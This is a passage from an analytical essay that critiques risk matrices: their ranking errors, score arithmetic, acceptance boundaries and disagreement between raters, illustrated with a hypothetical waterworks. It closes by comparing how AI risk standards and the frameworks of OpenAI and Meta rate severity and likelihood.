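Cox's most serious finding concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as severity rises. His example uses a two-by-two grid that divides both scales at 0.5. Hazards low on both scales rate "low", those high on both rate "high", and the rest rate "medium". Suppose every hazard's likelihood p and severity c satisfy p = 0.75 − c.

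| Severity (c) | Likelihood (p) | Rating | p × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

The risk, c × (0.75 − c), is largest at c = 0.375 and falls to 0.125 at c = 0.25 and c = 0.5, where the rating changes. Every low hazard between those points has a risk above 0.125, and every medium hazard outside them has a risk below it. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of hazards with different ratings in the wrong order. If hazards are spread evenly along the line, 44% of pairs have different ratings. Someone who follows the ratings and tosses a coin for ties would be right about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin every time.

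*Yet another article about risk matrices* (Talbot, 2023) objects that organisations rarely use two-by-two grids. The objection has some merit, because the three-by-three grid that meets Cox's requirements ranks every differently coloured pair on this line correctly. But that grid can still misrank other hazards whose likelihood falls as severity rises. For example, three hazards could have severities of 0.30, 0.35 and 1, and likelihoods of 1, 0.35 and 0.30 respectively. The grid colours the second hazard yellow and the other two green, which ranks the second highest even though its risk is 0.12 and each of the others has a risk of 0.30.

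Vatanpour and colleagues expected negative correlations between likelihood and severity to be common, because risk management makes serious harms rarer. They tested Cox's concern on real data for 12 transfusion infections. Likelihood and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, yet no infection had a higher rating than one with a larger calculated risk. The researchers found reversals only when they filled a gap in the data with invented hazards based on a fitted curve. The matrix rated two of these "medium", with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, but rated a real virus with a calculated risk of 3 "low". The severity values were the researchers' own judgements, so the test is not very strong, but it suggests that Cox's worst case is a real danger but not the usual result.

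### Adding and multiplying scores

Many organisations put a score in each cell instead of just a colour. In its *General aviation policy framework appendix b*, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority multiplies a likelihood score by an impact score, each from 1 to 5. A "rare" event with "very high" impact scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as an "almost certain" event with "very low" impact. An "unlikely" event with "medium" impact scores 2 × 3 = 6 and ranks above both. If each step on both scales stood for a factor of ten, the rare event would have ten times the expected harm of the unlikely one, despite its lower score.

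Adding the scores would put the two risks in the right order, with 1 + 5 = 6 against 2 + 3 = 5. This contradicts Talbot's claim in *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017) that adding and multiplying give the same results when setting priorities. In his later article, he lists multiplication as a way of using matrices that "sets them up to fail".

Adding scores suits logarithmic bands, which is why the International Maritime Organization's guidelines add a severity index to a frequency index. The car safety standard ISO 26262 also adds scores, for severity, exposure to the dangerous situation, and how hard it would be for the driver to control. A total of 7 gives the lowest of four safety levels and a total of 10 gives the highest. Krisper objects that one step can make an enormous difference, since moving from the highest level to the next can halve the development effort. People could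 disagree about that step, because two of the standard's examples of exposure, "a few times a year" and "once a month or more often", have no clear boundary between them.

Multiplying scores causes other problems. If a scale includes zero, a single zero makes the whole score zero, however severe the harm. Failure mode and effects analysis, a method for finding how products can fail, multiplies severity by other factors, including how hard a fault is to detect. Krisper points out that better detection can greatly reduce the score without making the hazard any less severe.

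### Reversing the direction of the scores

Organisations also disagree about whether 1 means the least or the most serious level. Five of the 30 papers in the oil and gas review use 1 for the most serious, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*. Thomas and colleagues found that this choice, which should be arbitrary, can change which risk comes first. They took a published drilling example with six levels on each axis and multiplied the scores with the levels numbered in each direction. The expected losses below use the probabilities and the midpoints they assigned to the losses.

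| Outcome | Probability and loss | Upward scores (high is worst) | Downward scores (low is worst) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40%, $3 million | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 × 3 = 6 | $1.2 million |
| Well-control problem | 10%, $12.5 million | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 × 2 = 8 | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5%, $50 million | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 1 = 5 | $2.5 million |

With upward scores, the loss of drilling fluid comes first and the blowout last, the reverse of their order by expected loss. With downward scores, the blowout comes first. The rankings differ because the scores are multiplied. Reversing a six-point scale turns a score of a into 7 − a, and the order of the products (7 − a)(7 − b) is not always the reverse of the order of the products ab. Adding the scores avoids this problem, because (7 − a) + (7 − b) is 14 minus the original sum.

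The ranking also depends on the width of the bands. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest probability band at 1% and made each later boundary a fixed multiple of the previous one. With a multiple of 2, the upward scores are 24 for the drilling fluid, 25 for the well-control problem and 24 for the blowout, so the well-control problem comes first. With a multiple of 2.5, the scores for the same well are 24, 20 and 18, so the drilling fluid comes first.

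Talbot replies that "well-control issues" and "blowout" are events with many possible causes and consequences, so no tool could assess them properly. Clearer descriptions would improve the estimates, but any three well-defined risks with these probabilities and losses would get the same scores and change rank in the same way.

The review also measures how much scores distort quantities, using a "lie factor", which is the proportional change in the quantity divided by the proportional change in the score. In the drilling example, moving from severity 3 to severity 4 raises the middle loss from $625,000 to $3 million, an increase of 380%, while the score rises by 33%, so the lie factor is about 11.4. In one of the reviewed papers, the average lie factor on the probability axis was 5,935. Geometric labels like those on the waterworks' grid have a lie factor of about 1, because the label rises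 tenfold when the quantity does.

### Whether better designs solve the problem

Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic axes because they help separate hazards of very different sizes. They are also partly exempt from Cox's ban on red cells along the edges, which depends on scales that start at zero. If the lowest severity band starts at one person in hospital, the left column doesn't contain risks close to zero at high likelihoods. But logarithmic bands still allow compression within cells and reversals between neighbouring ratings, as the waterworks' grid shows.

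More cells reduce both faults. The next table is for matrices with logarithmic bands that together cover a factor of 100,000 on each axis, no open-ended bands, and ratings that follow the diagonals of equal expected harm.

| Width of each band | Grid | Largest ratio within a cell | Largest possible reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 5 by 5, 25 cells | Almost 100 | Almost 10 |
| About threefold (√10) | 10 by 10, 100 cells | Almost 10 | Almost 3.2 |
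| Twofold | 17 by 17, 289 cells | Almost 4 | Almost 2 |

Narrower bands help only if assessors can tell them apart. Adding cells does little for readers who still see only four ratings, because each rating covers as wide a range as before.

Duijm took this idea to its limit in 2015 by recommending a continuous diagram instead of cells. The assessor plots each hazard at its estimated probability and severity, and the background colour changes with the level of risk. On logarithmic axes, all points with the same expected harm k lie on a straight line, log p + log c = log k, so a colour boundary can follow that line exactly. The hazards with 90 and 11 deaths would then be in the right order, and two hazards that shared a cell would appear at different points.

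A continuous diagram solves the geometric problem, but it requires a numeric estimate for every hazard. An organisation that chose a matrix because it had no numbers can't use the diagram, and one that has numbers could calculate the expected harm directly. The diagram is still a good way to show the results. The main difficulty is showing uncertainty, which the assessor can do by drawing lines around each point, as in the 2023 British register.

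Weather forecasters face the related problem that one storm can have many possible severities. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, propose a framework that derives warning levels from probabilistic forecasts. It is also meant to let forecasters check the warnings objectively afterwards, which has been difficult with ordinary matrices. The approach suits hazards that occur often enough to provide a record, but the waterworks has too few leaks for that.

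### Caution or abolition

Cox concluded that organisations should use risk matrices with caution and carefully explain the judgements built into them. Talbot rightly points out that Cox didn't call for an end to them. Vatanpour and colleagues also advise against abandoning them entirely, but Thomas and colleagues think nobody should use a matrix for a decision of any consequence.

Krisper also wants to abolish them, and he lists 24 problems to support his case. Most arise before anyone makes a decision:

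| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Choosing the factors | Missing factors, correlated factors, irrelevant factors, non-linear effects |
| Rating each factor | Ordinal scales, arbitrary numbering, range compression, vague definitions, lost uncertainty, jumps at band edges, biased assessors, inconsistent assessors |
| Combining the ratings | Undefined arithmetic, arbitrary formulas, one factor that dominates, ignored correlations |
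| Ranking the results | Arbitrary thresholds, inconsistency with the real risks, incoherence (such as a rating that stays the same when the risk doubles), ties, rank reversal |

Some problems on the list also affect numeric methods, so its length overstates the case against matrices. Krisper accepts that choosing the wrong factors is a danger for numeric methods too, although statistics can reveal some of the mistakes. Biased assessors will also give biased numbers. Range compression and rank reversal are stronger objections to matrices, because a matrix can introduce them even when every estimate is correct.

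Talbot responds to all four of Cox's main criticisms. He advises dealing with poor resolution by combining long lists of risks until about 20 or 30 remain, and says that in his experience, addressing the top ten usually addresses the next twenty too. Shorter lists are easier to discuss, but his advice works only if the matrix ranks the right ten risks at the top.

On ranking errors, he argues that rare disasters and frequent minor harms are difficult for every method. They are hard to estimate, but multiplying accurate numeric estimates of probability and consequence would rank all of Cox's p = 0.75 − c hazards correctly, whereas the matrix gets the order wrong even with perfect estimates.

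Cox also says that an organisation can't allocate money well using ratings alone. Talbot replies that this was never the purpose of a matrix, because the international standard ISO 31000 leaves the choice of safeguards to a later stage. This is a good point if organisations carry out that stage. A manager choosing between a £1 million safeguard for a "high" risk and a £10,000 one for a "medium" risk needs to know how much harm each would prevent, and the ratings don't show this.

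His most useful answer is to the last criticism, ambiguous inputs. Each entry should name the source of the risk, the event, the asset affected and the consequence, with explicit definitions of likelihood and severity. The oil and gas papers show why explicit definitions are needed, since one defines "frequent" as more than once a year and another as more than once in ten years.

Talbot also disputes the evidence of "centring bias", a tendency to choose scores in the middle of a scale. In the six oil and gas papers with enough data, 83% of probability scores and 52% of severity scores avoided the extremes. Talbot thinks the scores reflect the actual risks, because companies deal with likely disasters quickly and don't record trivial risks. These percentages can't show whether the scores are biased, because an even spread over a five-point scale would put 60% of scores in the middle three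 categories. A proper test would compare the scores with independent estimates of the same risks.

Neither critics nor defenders of risk matrices have much evidence on whether matrices improve decisions. Cox found little research on the question, and Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing an improvement. Talbot argues that many successful organisations use matrices, but this is weak evidence because unsuccessful ones may use them just as much.

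### What depends on equating risk with expected harm

Cox's tests assume that the right order is the order of expected harm. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that risk also depends on how much the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. He considers the matrix's colours meaningless as a description of the decision-maker's risk if somebody else chooses them.

One simple way to reflect preferences about severity is to rank hazards by p × cᵏ, where p is the probability, c is the harm and k is the weight on severity. If k is 1, this is expected harm. If k is 1.5, an accident that kills 100 people counts about 32 times as much as one that kills 10. A matrix can include such a weight without anyone noticing. For example, a US Army grid that Wall reproduces adds 0.4 times the likelihood level to 0.6 times the severity level. If each step up either scale meant a tenfold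 increase, this would rank hazards as k = 1.5 does, but Wall finds no explanation for the weights. The studies of individual choices that he cites instead suggest values of k between 0.5 and 0.8, so that each additional loss matters a little less than the one before.

Some of the faults remain under any reasonable choice of k. The hazard with 90 deaths is about 18% less likely than the one with 11, so it is the larger risk for anyone who thinks 90 deaths are at least 1.23 times as bad as 11. The rule against red cells next to green ones also applies to some measures of risk other than expected harm. It holds whenever a rise in likelihood can offset a small enough drop in severity, because the lines of equal risk then slope downwards.

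The fuel-leak case is less certain. A large spill is 160 times the size of a small one, but small spills are 840 times as common. The military rating is right if a large spill does more than 840 times as much damage as a small one, perhaps because small amounts evaporate before reaching a stream.

The worse-than-random result depends even more on how risk is measured. If k is 2, the hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.15 has a weighted risk of 0.054, while the one with a severity of 0.3 and a likelihood of 0.45 has a weighted risk of 0.041. The matrix rates the first "medium" and the second "low", so it now ranks them in the right order.

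This gives an organisation a partial defence when its matrix ranks risks differently from expected harm. MIL-STD-882E rates a 1 in 10 million chance of a $10 million loss as "medium" and a 1 in 200 chance of a $90,000 loss as "low", although the expected losses are $1 and $450 respectively. The weight k would have to be at least about 2.3 to justify this order. An organisation especially concerned about disasters might choose such a weight, but it should choose it before assigning ratings to the cells, then check that the same weight justifies the other cells.

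## Using a matrix to decide which risks are acceptable

A matrix becomes a risk tolerance when an organisation attaches a decision to each rating. In the oil and gas industry, according to JPT, green means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means that the company must reduce the risk. If the waterworks accepts hazards it rates "low" or "medium" and refuses those it rates "high" or "very high", its acceptance boundary runs between "medium" and "high".

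### From the first rating to the signature

The US military standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, sets out a full procedure, which the waterworks could apply to its contaminated water as follows:

1. The team describes the hazard and rates it. This first rating, the "initial risk", stays on file as a fixed baseline. Here it is "high", for a 1 in 300 chance a year of putting 400 people in hospital.
2. The team looks for safeguards in a set order. It tries first to remove the hazard altogether, then to change the design, then to add protective devices, then to add warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective clothing come last, and the team should avoid relying on them alone for hazards in the two gravest severity categories.
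3. It estimates how far each safeguard would reduce the risk and sets a target. With the second filter, the target would be "medium".
4. It installs the safeguards and checks by analysis, inspection, demonstration or testing that they work.
5. It rates the residual risk, and somebody with the authority to accept that rating does so before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

Jensen, Bird and Nichols (2022), in *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, describe a variant in which the team first rates the hazard as if it had no safeguards, then rates it again after adding each one. The series of ratings can later help an employer show that it took reasonable care. The first rating is probably the least reliable, because the team has to partly imagine the situation it is rating, such as a chlorine store without valves.

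A bulletin from the USAF Airworthiness Office uses one matrix to identify both the level of risk and the level of authority needed to accept it. Under the military standard, a representative of the system's users who is equal in rank to the person accepting the risk must also agree to any "serious" or "high" risk.

No cell in the military matrix is therefore off limits, because a sufficiently senior official can accept even a "high" risk. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without more safeguards. That is much weaker than a fixed limit, but it does put the worst risks in front of somebody who can pay for safeguards or stop the project. The waterworks could combine the two approaches:

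| Residual risk | Decision | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept | Site manager |
| Medium | Accept once further reduction is no longer reasonably practicable | Operations director |
| High | Refuse, except for a fixed period while repairs are under way | Chief executive |
| Very high | Refuse | Nobody |

Jensen and colleagues report that several experts advise against accepting or rejecting a risk based only on its cell in the matrix, because the rating team would then be making the decision without information such as costs and benefits. This is a good reason to let managers decide on "medium" risks. It is a weaker reason to let them accept risks with the top rating, because a limit has little effect if managers can waive it whenever it becomes expensive. AI developers face the same choice between a fixed rule and managers' judgement when they decide whether to release a model.

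A signature covers only the plant as it was when the team rated it. The military standard requires a new acceptance if experience shows that a risk is greater than people thought, and one system may need separate acceptances for a test and for normal use. Under the table above, a site manager who wants to avoid involving the chief executive has a reason to rate a "high" hazard as "medium", so somebody else should do the rating.

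### The numeric limits inside a boundary

Managers who draw a boundary through numeric bands have set numeric limits, even if they didn't mean to. In each column of the waterworks' grid, the limit is the top of the likelihood band for the highest cell the managers accept. Multiplying that likelihood by the highest severity in the column gives the largest expected harm they would accept from one hazard.

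| People in hospital | Highest accepted likelihood in any year | Largest accepted expected harm (admissions a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | No limit | About 9 |
| 10–99 | 1 in 100 | About 1 |
| 100–999 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 for 10,000 people, 2 for 200,000 |

The three middle columns set consistent limits on expected harm, but the first allows about nine times as much, because the managers accept its top cell, which includes probabilities up to certainty. Splitting the top row at 10% would limit the first column to a probability of 1 in 10 and an expected harm of 0.9. It would also fix the ranking error in that row. The last column has no upper limit on harm, so the expected harm it permits depends on the size of the town.

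In the column for 10–99 people, the boundary is also a hundred times looser than the managers' existing limit on chlorine releases, so they have to keep that limit as a separate rule.

The military matrix is much less consistent. The standard's main text puts "improbable" at generally less than one in a million. Suppose a programme took its other bands from the standard's examples, accepted "medium" risks and refused "serious" ones. Its limits on financial losses, for each unit of exposure, would be:

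| Loss | Accepted probability | Largest accepted expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | Any | Almost $100,000 |
| $100,000 to under $1 million | Under 1 in 100 | Almost $10,000 |
| $1 million to under $10 million | Under 1 in 1,000 | Almost $10,000 |
| $10 million or more | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Almost $10 for a $10 million loss |

The programme could accept a 1 in 1,100 chance of losing $9.9 million, an expected loss of $9,000. It would have to refuse a 1 in 900,000 chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of about $11. Extra aversion to very large losses can't explain the difference, because the second loss is only 1% larger than the first.

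The strict limit makes more sense for deaths, but the matrix applies the same boundary to $10 million losses because it puts both in one category. Jensen and colleagues cite several authors who recommend separate matrices for different kinds of harm, such as injuries to employees and damage to property. An organisation can tell when it needs separate matrices by reading the limits off its matrix.

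Organisations with the same grid can also draw very different boundaries. Jensen and colleagues describe a survey by Kaya, Ward and Clarkson in which 99 English hospitals used a five-by-five matrix with the same cell scores, from 1 to 25. The hospitals grouped those scores into colours in 28 ways. Three colours were used by 23 hospitals, four by 70 and five by 6. Hospitals may have good reasons to tolerate different levels of risk, but a manager who has never worked out the limits the colours represent can't give those reasons.

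### Splitting one hazard into many

An acceptance boundary applies to each entry on the list of hazards, so the result depends on what the team counts as one entry. Suppose the limit for a catastrophic hazard is one in a million a year, and a team finds 20 different ways in which a plant could kill somebody. Each has a probability of 1 in 2 million a year, half the limit, so all 20 pass. Together they come to:

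20 × 0.5 in a million = 10 in a million, or 1 in 100,000 a year

That is ten times the limit. The sum is exact if no two of the accidents can happen in the same year, and very nearly exact if they are independent. If they tend to happen together, perhaps because one fire would cause several of them, the chance of at least one is lower than the sum.

This can happen without any cheating. A more careful analysis usually produces a longer list of more specific, rarer scenarios, so a plant can appear safer just because its engineers studied it in more detail. The waterworks' contaminated water hazard is rated "high" at about 333 in 100,000 a year. If the plant has four filters that are equally likely to fail, a team could list each one as a separate hazard at about 83 in 100,000. All four would be rated "medium", and the managers could accept a risk they previously had to refuse, even though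 the filters hadn't changed.

As one remedy, the waterworks could group hazards by requiring a single entry for everything that leads to the same harm to the same people, with the causes listed underneath. "Contaminated water reaches the town" would then be one hazard with four causes. The managers should write this rule before anyone rates a hazard, and have a reviewer approve any later splitting of an entry.

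Grouping doesn't help with 20 distinct hazards, so the organisation also needs a limit on total risk. MIL-STD-882E has no such limit among its general requirements, which deal with hazards one at a time. Splitting a hazard can't get around a limit on the total, such as the US launch rules' cap on expected casualties, because the parts still add up to the same amount.

Teams can't add up ratings, because 20 "low" risks don't amount to any particular higher rating. They can, however, use numeric bands to roughly check the total. If the waterworks has 12 hazards in the row that ends at 10 in 100,000, their total is at most 120 in 100,000, or about 1 in 830 a year. If that is within the limit for the total, the team can stop. Otherwise it needs proper estimates, starting with the largest hazards.

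Aviation regulators instead started with a limit on the total risk and divided it among an assumed 100 dangerous failure conditions. This keeps the total within the limit only if the assumed number is about right. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit of one in a billion, would have ten times the intended accident rate.

The same arithmetic applies to a company with many sites. If it runs 50 waterworks and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a serious chlorine release, the chance of a release at one or more of them is about 1 in 200 a year. Residents care mostly about the plant next to them, but the company and its regulator also have to think about all 50, so a limit for each plant and a limit for the whole company are both worth setting.

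### Safeguards that leave a hazard in the same cell

A safeguard can greatly reduce a risk without changing its rating. Suppose a monitor on the filters would cut the likelihood of contaminated water by two-thirds, from 333 to 111 in 100,000 a year. The expected harm would fall from 1.33 to 0.44 hospital admissions a year, but the hazard would stay in the same row and still be rated "high".

A second hazard has a likelihood of 110 in 100,000 and would put 100 people in hospital. A minor repair that cut the likelihood by a tenth, to 99 in 100,000, would lower the rating from "high" to "medium". It would prevent only 0.011 admissions a year, about one-eightieth of what the monitor would prevent. A manager who can afford only the monitor or the repair, and has to report progress as changes in ratings, will be tempted to choose the repair.

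Rating the hazard again after each safeguard can also mislead the team about which safeguards help. If two safeguards each halve the likelihood of contaminated water, the first brings it from 333 to 167 in 100,000, which is still "high", and the second brings it to 83, which is "medium". Whichever one the team adds second appears to be the only one that helps. Somebody might later remove the other to save money, which would make the hazard "high" again.

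The team should therefore record the size of each reduction next to the rating, as in "high, now three times less likely". Even engineers who can't estimate a likelihood can often say roughly how much a safeguard reduces it. When they do have estimates, they should compare safeguards by the expected harm each prevents relative to its cost, and use the rating only to check whether the residual risk is acceptable.

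### How far raters disagree

A boundary also works only if different assessors put the same hazard on the same side of it. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that assessors often don't. According to Jensen and colleagues, Ball and Watt had students use a five-by-five matrix to score photographs of three public places with unprotected edges, where a fall could be fatal. The students knew the basics of using a matrix but had no training in judging likelihood or severity.

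Different people gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute this to differences in worldview and belief that assessors seldom state. Misreading likelihood words can add to the variation, but defining those words more clearly won't settle a disagreement about how much danger the public should tolerate.

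*Are We Objective?* (Kosovac, Davidson and Malano, 2019) is a better test of professional practice than a study of students looking at photographs, because it surveyed 77 people who make project decisions at four Melbourne water authorities and had carried out risk assessments before. Each person scored seven fictional projects using their own organisation's procedure, and the researchers converted all the scores to a scale with a maximum of 25. The table gives the range within one standard deviation of the average, which covers roughly two-thirds of the assessors.

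| Project | Range of scores | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a pipe along a busy road | 3.2–10.3 | Low to high |
| Building a pump station | 4.8–15.2 | Low to high |
| Building a recycled water plant | 5.4–16.0 | Medium to high |
| Campaign to save water | 3.0–13.4 | Low to high |
| Recycled water for drinking | 7.3–20.2 | Medium to extreme |
| Treating water with radiation | 6.6–18.7 | Medium to extreme |
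| Removing fluoride from drinking water | 4.2–16.1 | Low to high |

The first four projects were routine work, yet people disagreed about them nearly as much as about the unfamiliar ones. Scores also varied widely within each authority, so differences between the four procedures don't explain the disagreement. If the scores follow the bell curve that Kosovac and colleagues fitted, two randomly chosen assessors would give the pipe replacement the same rating less than 40% of the time. If each assessor picked one of the four ratings at random, they would agree 25% of the time.

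For an acceptance decision, whether a rating falls above or below the cutoff matters more than the exact rating. On the same bell curve, between one in eight and one in five assessors would rate the pipe replacement "high" or "extreme". This is a range because the study gives two slightly different sets of boundaries between ratings. An authority that refused risks rated "high" or above would usually approve the project, but would sometimes refuse it because of who assessed it.

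In the podcast episode *How subjective is technical risk assessment?*, the safety researchers Provan and Rae defend the study's choice of participants, because these people use the method at work. They have more doubts about the task, because the project descriptions were only a couple of paragraphs long and assessors had to give each whole project one score. One person might have been thinking of a traffic accident and another of a burst main. Rae also has reservations about the statistics. The fitted curve is rough, since for one project it puts the top of the 95% range at 29 on a scale that ends at 25.

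The study therefore probably overstates how much professionals would disagree about a well-described hazard. But better descriptions are unlikely to remove the problem, because reflection and learning helped so little in Ball and Watt's study. The waterworks should name the outcome, the period and the existing safeguards in each entry, and have at least three people rate it separately before they discuss it. If their ratings fall on both sides of the boundary, the decision should go to whoever signs for risks at the higher rating. The waterworks should not average the ratings, because that would hide the disagreement from the person who most needs to know about it.

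### Avoiding the extreme categories

Raters may also share a bias, which comparing their answers won't reveal. Krisper cites research showing that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale. Smith, Siefert and Drain (2009), in *Risk matrix input data biases*, looked for such biases in risk matrices from industry, using Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's findings on how people misjudge probabilities and values. They found evidence that likelihood ratings were drawn towards the middle and that severity ratings were too high. Talbot's view that mid-scale scores reflect the actual risks could explain some of the mid-scale likelihood ratings, but not the high severity ratings.

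Avoiding the top of a likelihood scale is more dangerous than avoiding the bottom. On the waterworks' grid, a 2% chance a year of putting 50 people in hospital is in the top row and rates "high". A rater who avoids that row will choose the next one down, where the hazard is "medium" and the managers can accept it. A 1 in 200,000 chance of putting 400 people in hospital is in the bottom row and rates "low". A rater who avoids that row will move the hazard up to "medium", which creates some unnecessary work. If raters also exaggerate severity, the two biases partly cancel out for likely hazards, but both push the rating up for rare ones.

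People may not avoid the bottom of a scale built for rare harms. Wall reports research in which people treated probabilities up to about 5% as zero. Every row of the waterworks' grid except the top one is at or below 1%, so its raters might put too many hazards in the bottom row rather than too few.

Krisper suggests adding a level beyond the existing extreme, so that people avoid a category they rarely need. For the waterworks, splitting the top row at 10% would also do this, and a rater who avoided the new top row would still rate a hazard that puts 50 people in hospital "high". Hiding the categories from the raters is more reliable. They can answer "1 in how many years?" and "how many people?", and a colleague or a spreadsheet can find the cell.

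## Severity and likelihood ratings in AI risk frameworks

Like a waterworks, a company deciding whether to release an AI model rates a risk, reduces it, and has somebody accept what remains. But the company has less evidence. A waterworks can count pump failures and measure its chlorine, whereas nobody has comparable data on terrorists who get help from a chatbot. AI standards have kept the traditional definition of risk, which combines severity and likelihood. The large developers have kept severity, at least roughly, but have mostly replaced likelihood with a description of what the model can do.

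### Standards that ask for ratings but supply no scale

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the map function, an organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified. In the manage function, it uses both to decide which risks to treat first. The framework provides no rating bands for either. Its nearest equivalent to an acceptance boundary is a rule that development and deployment should stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risks, but each organisation mostly decides which risks are unacceptable.

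ISO/IEC 23894, an international guidance standard from the same year, applies the general risk process of ISO 31000 to AI. Organisations analyse consequences and likelihood, then compare the results with their own criteria. They also consider consequences for individuals and society separately from those for the business, so a fault that costs the company little can still rate as severe. Two companies could both follow the standard and one could rate a chatbot "low" while the other rates the same chatbot "critical", because neither word has a fixed meaning.

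*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI risk frameworks set out useful procedures but often lack methods for estimating risk numerically and recording uncertainty. Without those methods, an organisation can't show that its procedures reduce risk by a meaningful amount. Wisakanto and colleagues propose their own method to fill this gap, so they have an interest in finding a gap, but the missing rating scales are easy to confirm.

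### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the AI Act. Enforcement starts in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The relevant rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers "systemic" risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

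A company that signs the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". One of the European Commission's examples is a matrix position with probability "unlikely" and impact "high", and another gives the position as ranges of percentage probability and damage in euros. A developer can therefore comply without defining terms such as "unlikely" or "high".

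The Code also requires developers to describe in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four risks it singles out (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation), they must use risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Adding risk estimates to the definitions is optional.

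Under the Code, a developer must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may set its limit in terms of capability. A capability limit can be sensible if someone has worked out how much harm a model with that capability could cause. The Code requires developers to justify the connection between the limit and the estimated risk, but doesn't prescribe a calculation.

In other respects, the Code improves on the military standard. Developers must judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. They must also include a safety margin that allows for capabilities improving after the assessment, tests missing some of what the model can do, and people getting around safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

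A signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. No senior official can accept an unacceptable risk, whereas MIL-STD-882E allows one to accept a "high" risk. The developer still decides what is acceptable, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that setting the tiers beforehand keeps the developer from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. However, the developer may update its framework if it records how and why.

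The developer's report on each model must justify the acceptance decision and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The waterworks could usefully do the same, because an inspector learns much more from "low, as long as both filters are working" than from "low".

### What three developers measure

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets a numeric threshold for severity. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The company wrote the framework partly to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which uses the same two figures. There is only one severity band and it has no upper limit, so 60 deaths and 6 million deaths both qualify as severe harm. Because deaths are counted per incident, a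 thousand separate crimes that each kill one person would not meet the threshold.

OpenAI publishes no maximum probability of harm, although it estimates that probability for three of its four kinds of risk and considers the "scale and probability of harm" when it judges residual risk. Readers can't tell whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of killing 60 people (0.6 expected deaths), a 1 in 1,000,000 chance (0.00006 expected deaths), both or neither. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses almost the same phrase about scale and probability in a 2025 template for developers' frameworks, also without numbers.

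OpenAI sorts capabilities into tiers. For chemical and biological weapons, a tier 1 model gives little advantage over public information, or gives experts minor help. A tier 2 model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. A tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

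Tests inform the choice of tier, but the decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI treats a one-off capability test as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, which adds a safety margin.

OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them. The company calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. The public document only summarizes the company's framework for EU purposes, so the full version may go further.

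Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its framework, puts severity into words. Its cyber scenarios involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", and its general test for a catastrophe is that the effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. Instead of a probability, it asks how much the model would add to a scenario. There are three ratings:

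- **Moderate or lower:** the model has relevant capabilities but couldn't substantially contribute to any catastrophic scenario.
- **High:** releasing the model could substantially contribute to one.
- **Critical:** merely continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to one, or releasing it could "uniquely enable" one and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned release.

The critical rating also covers new catastrophic risks that the company can't mitigate and whose likelihood or severity nobody can adequately bound. Assessors who can't estimate a risk can therefore record that, rather than hide the problem in a middle category.

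Meta uses numeric thresholds for test scores. In its first round of hacking tests, it gives the model ten attempts at each simple challenge. If the model's chance of succeeding at least once is below 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower". If the ten attempts are independent, 75% means a success rate of about 13% per attempt, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75. Meta provisionally rates a model "high" if it reaches 75% in any category, and won't release it in that form until it has undergone harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic company network without triggering an alarm.

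These figures are measurable, as the Code requires, but 75% is a score on an exercise, not the probability of an attack on a hospital. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide whether to accept the risk. They may approve the release of a "high" or "critical" model only with safeguards that reduce its risk to "moderate or lower".

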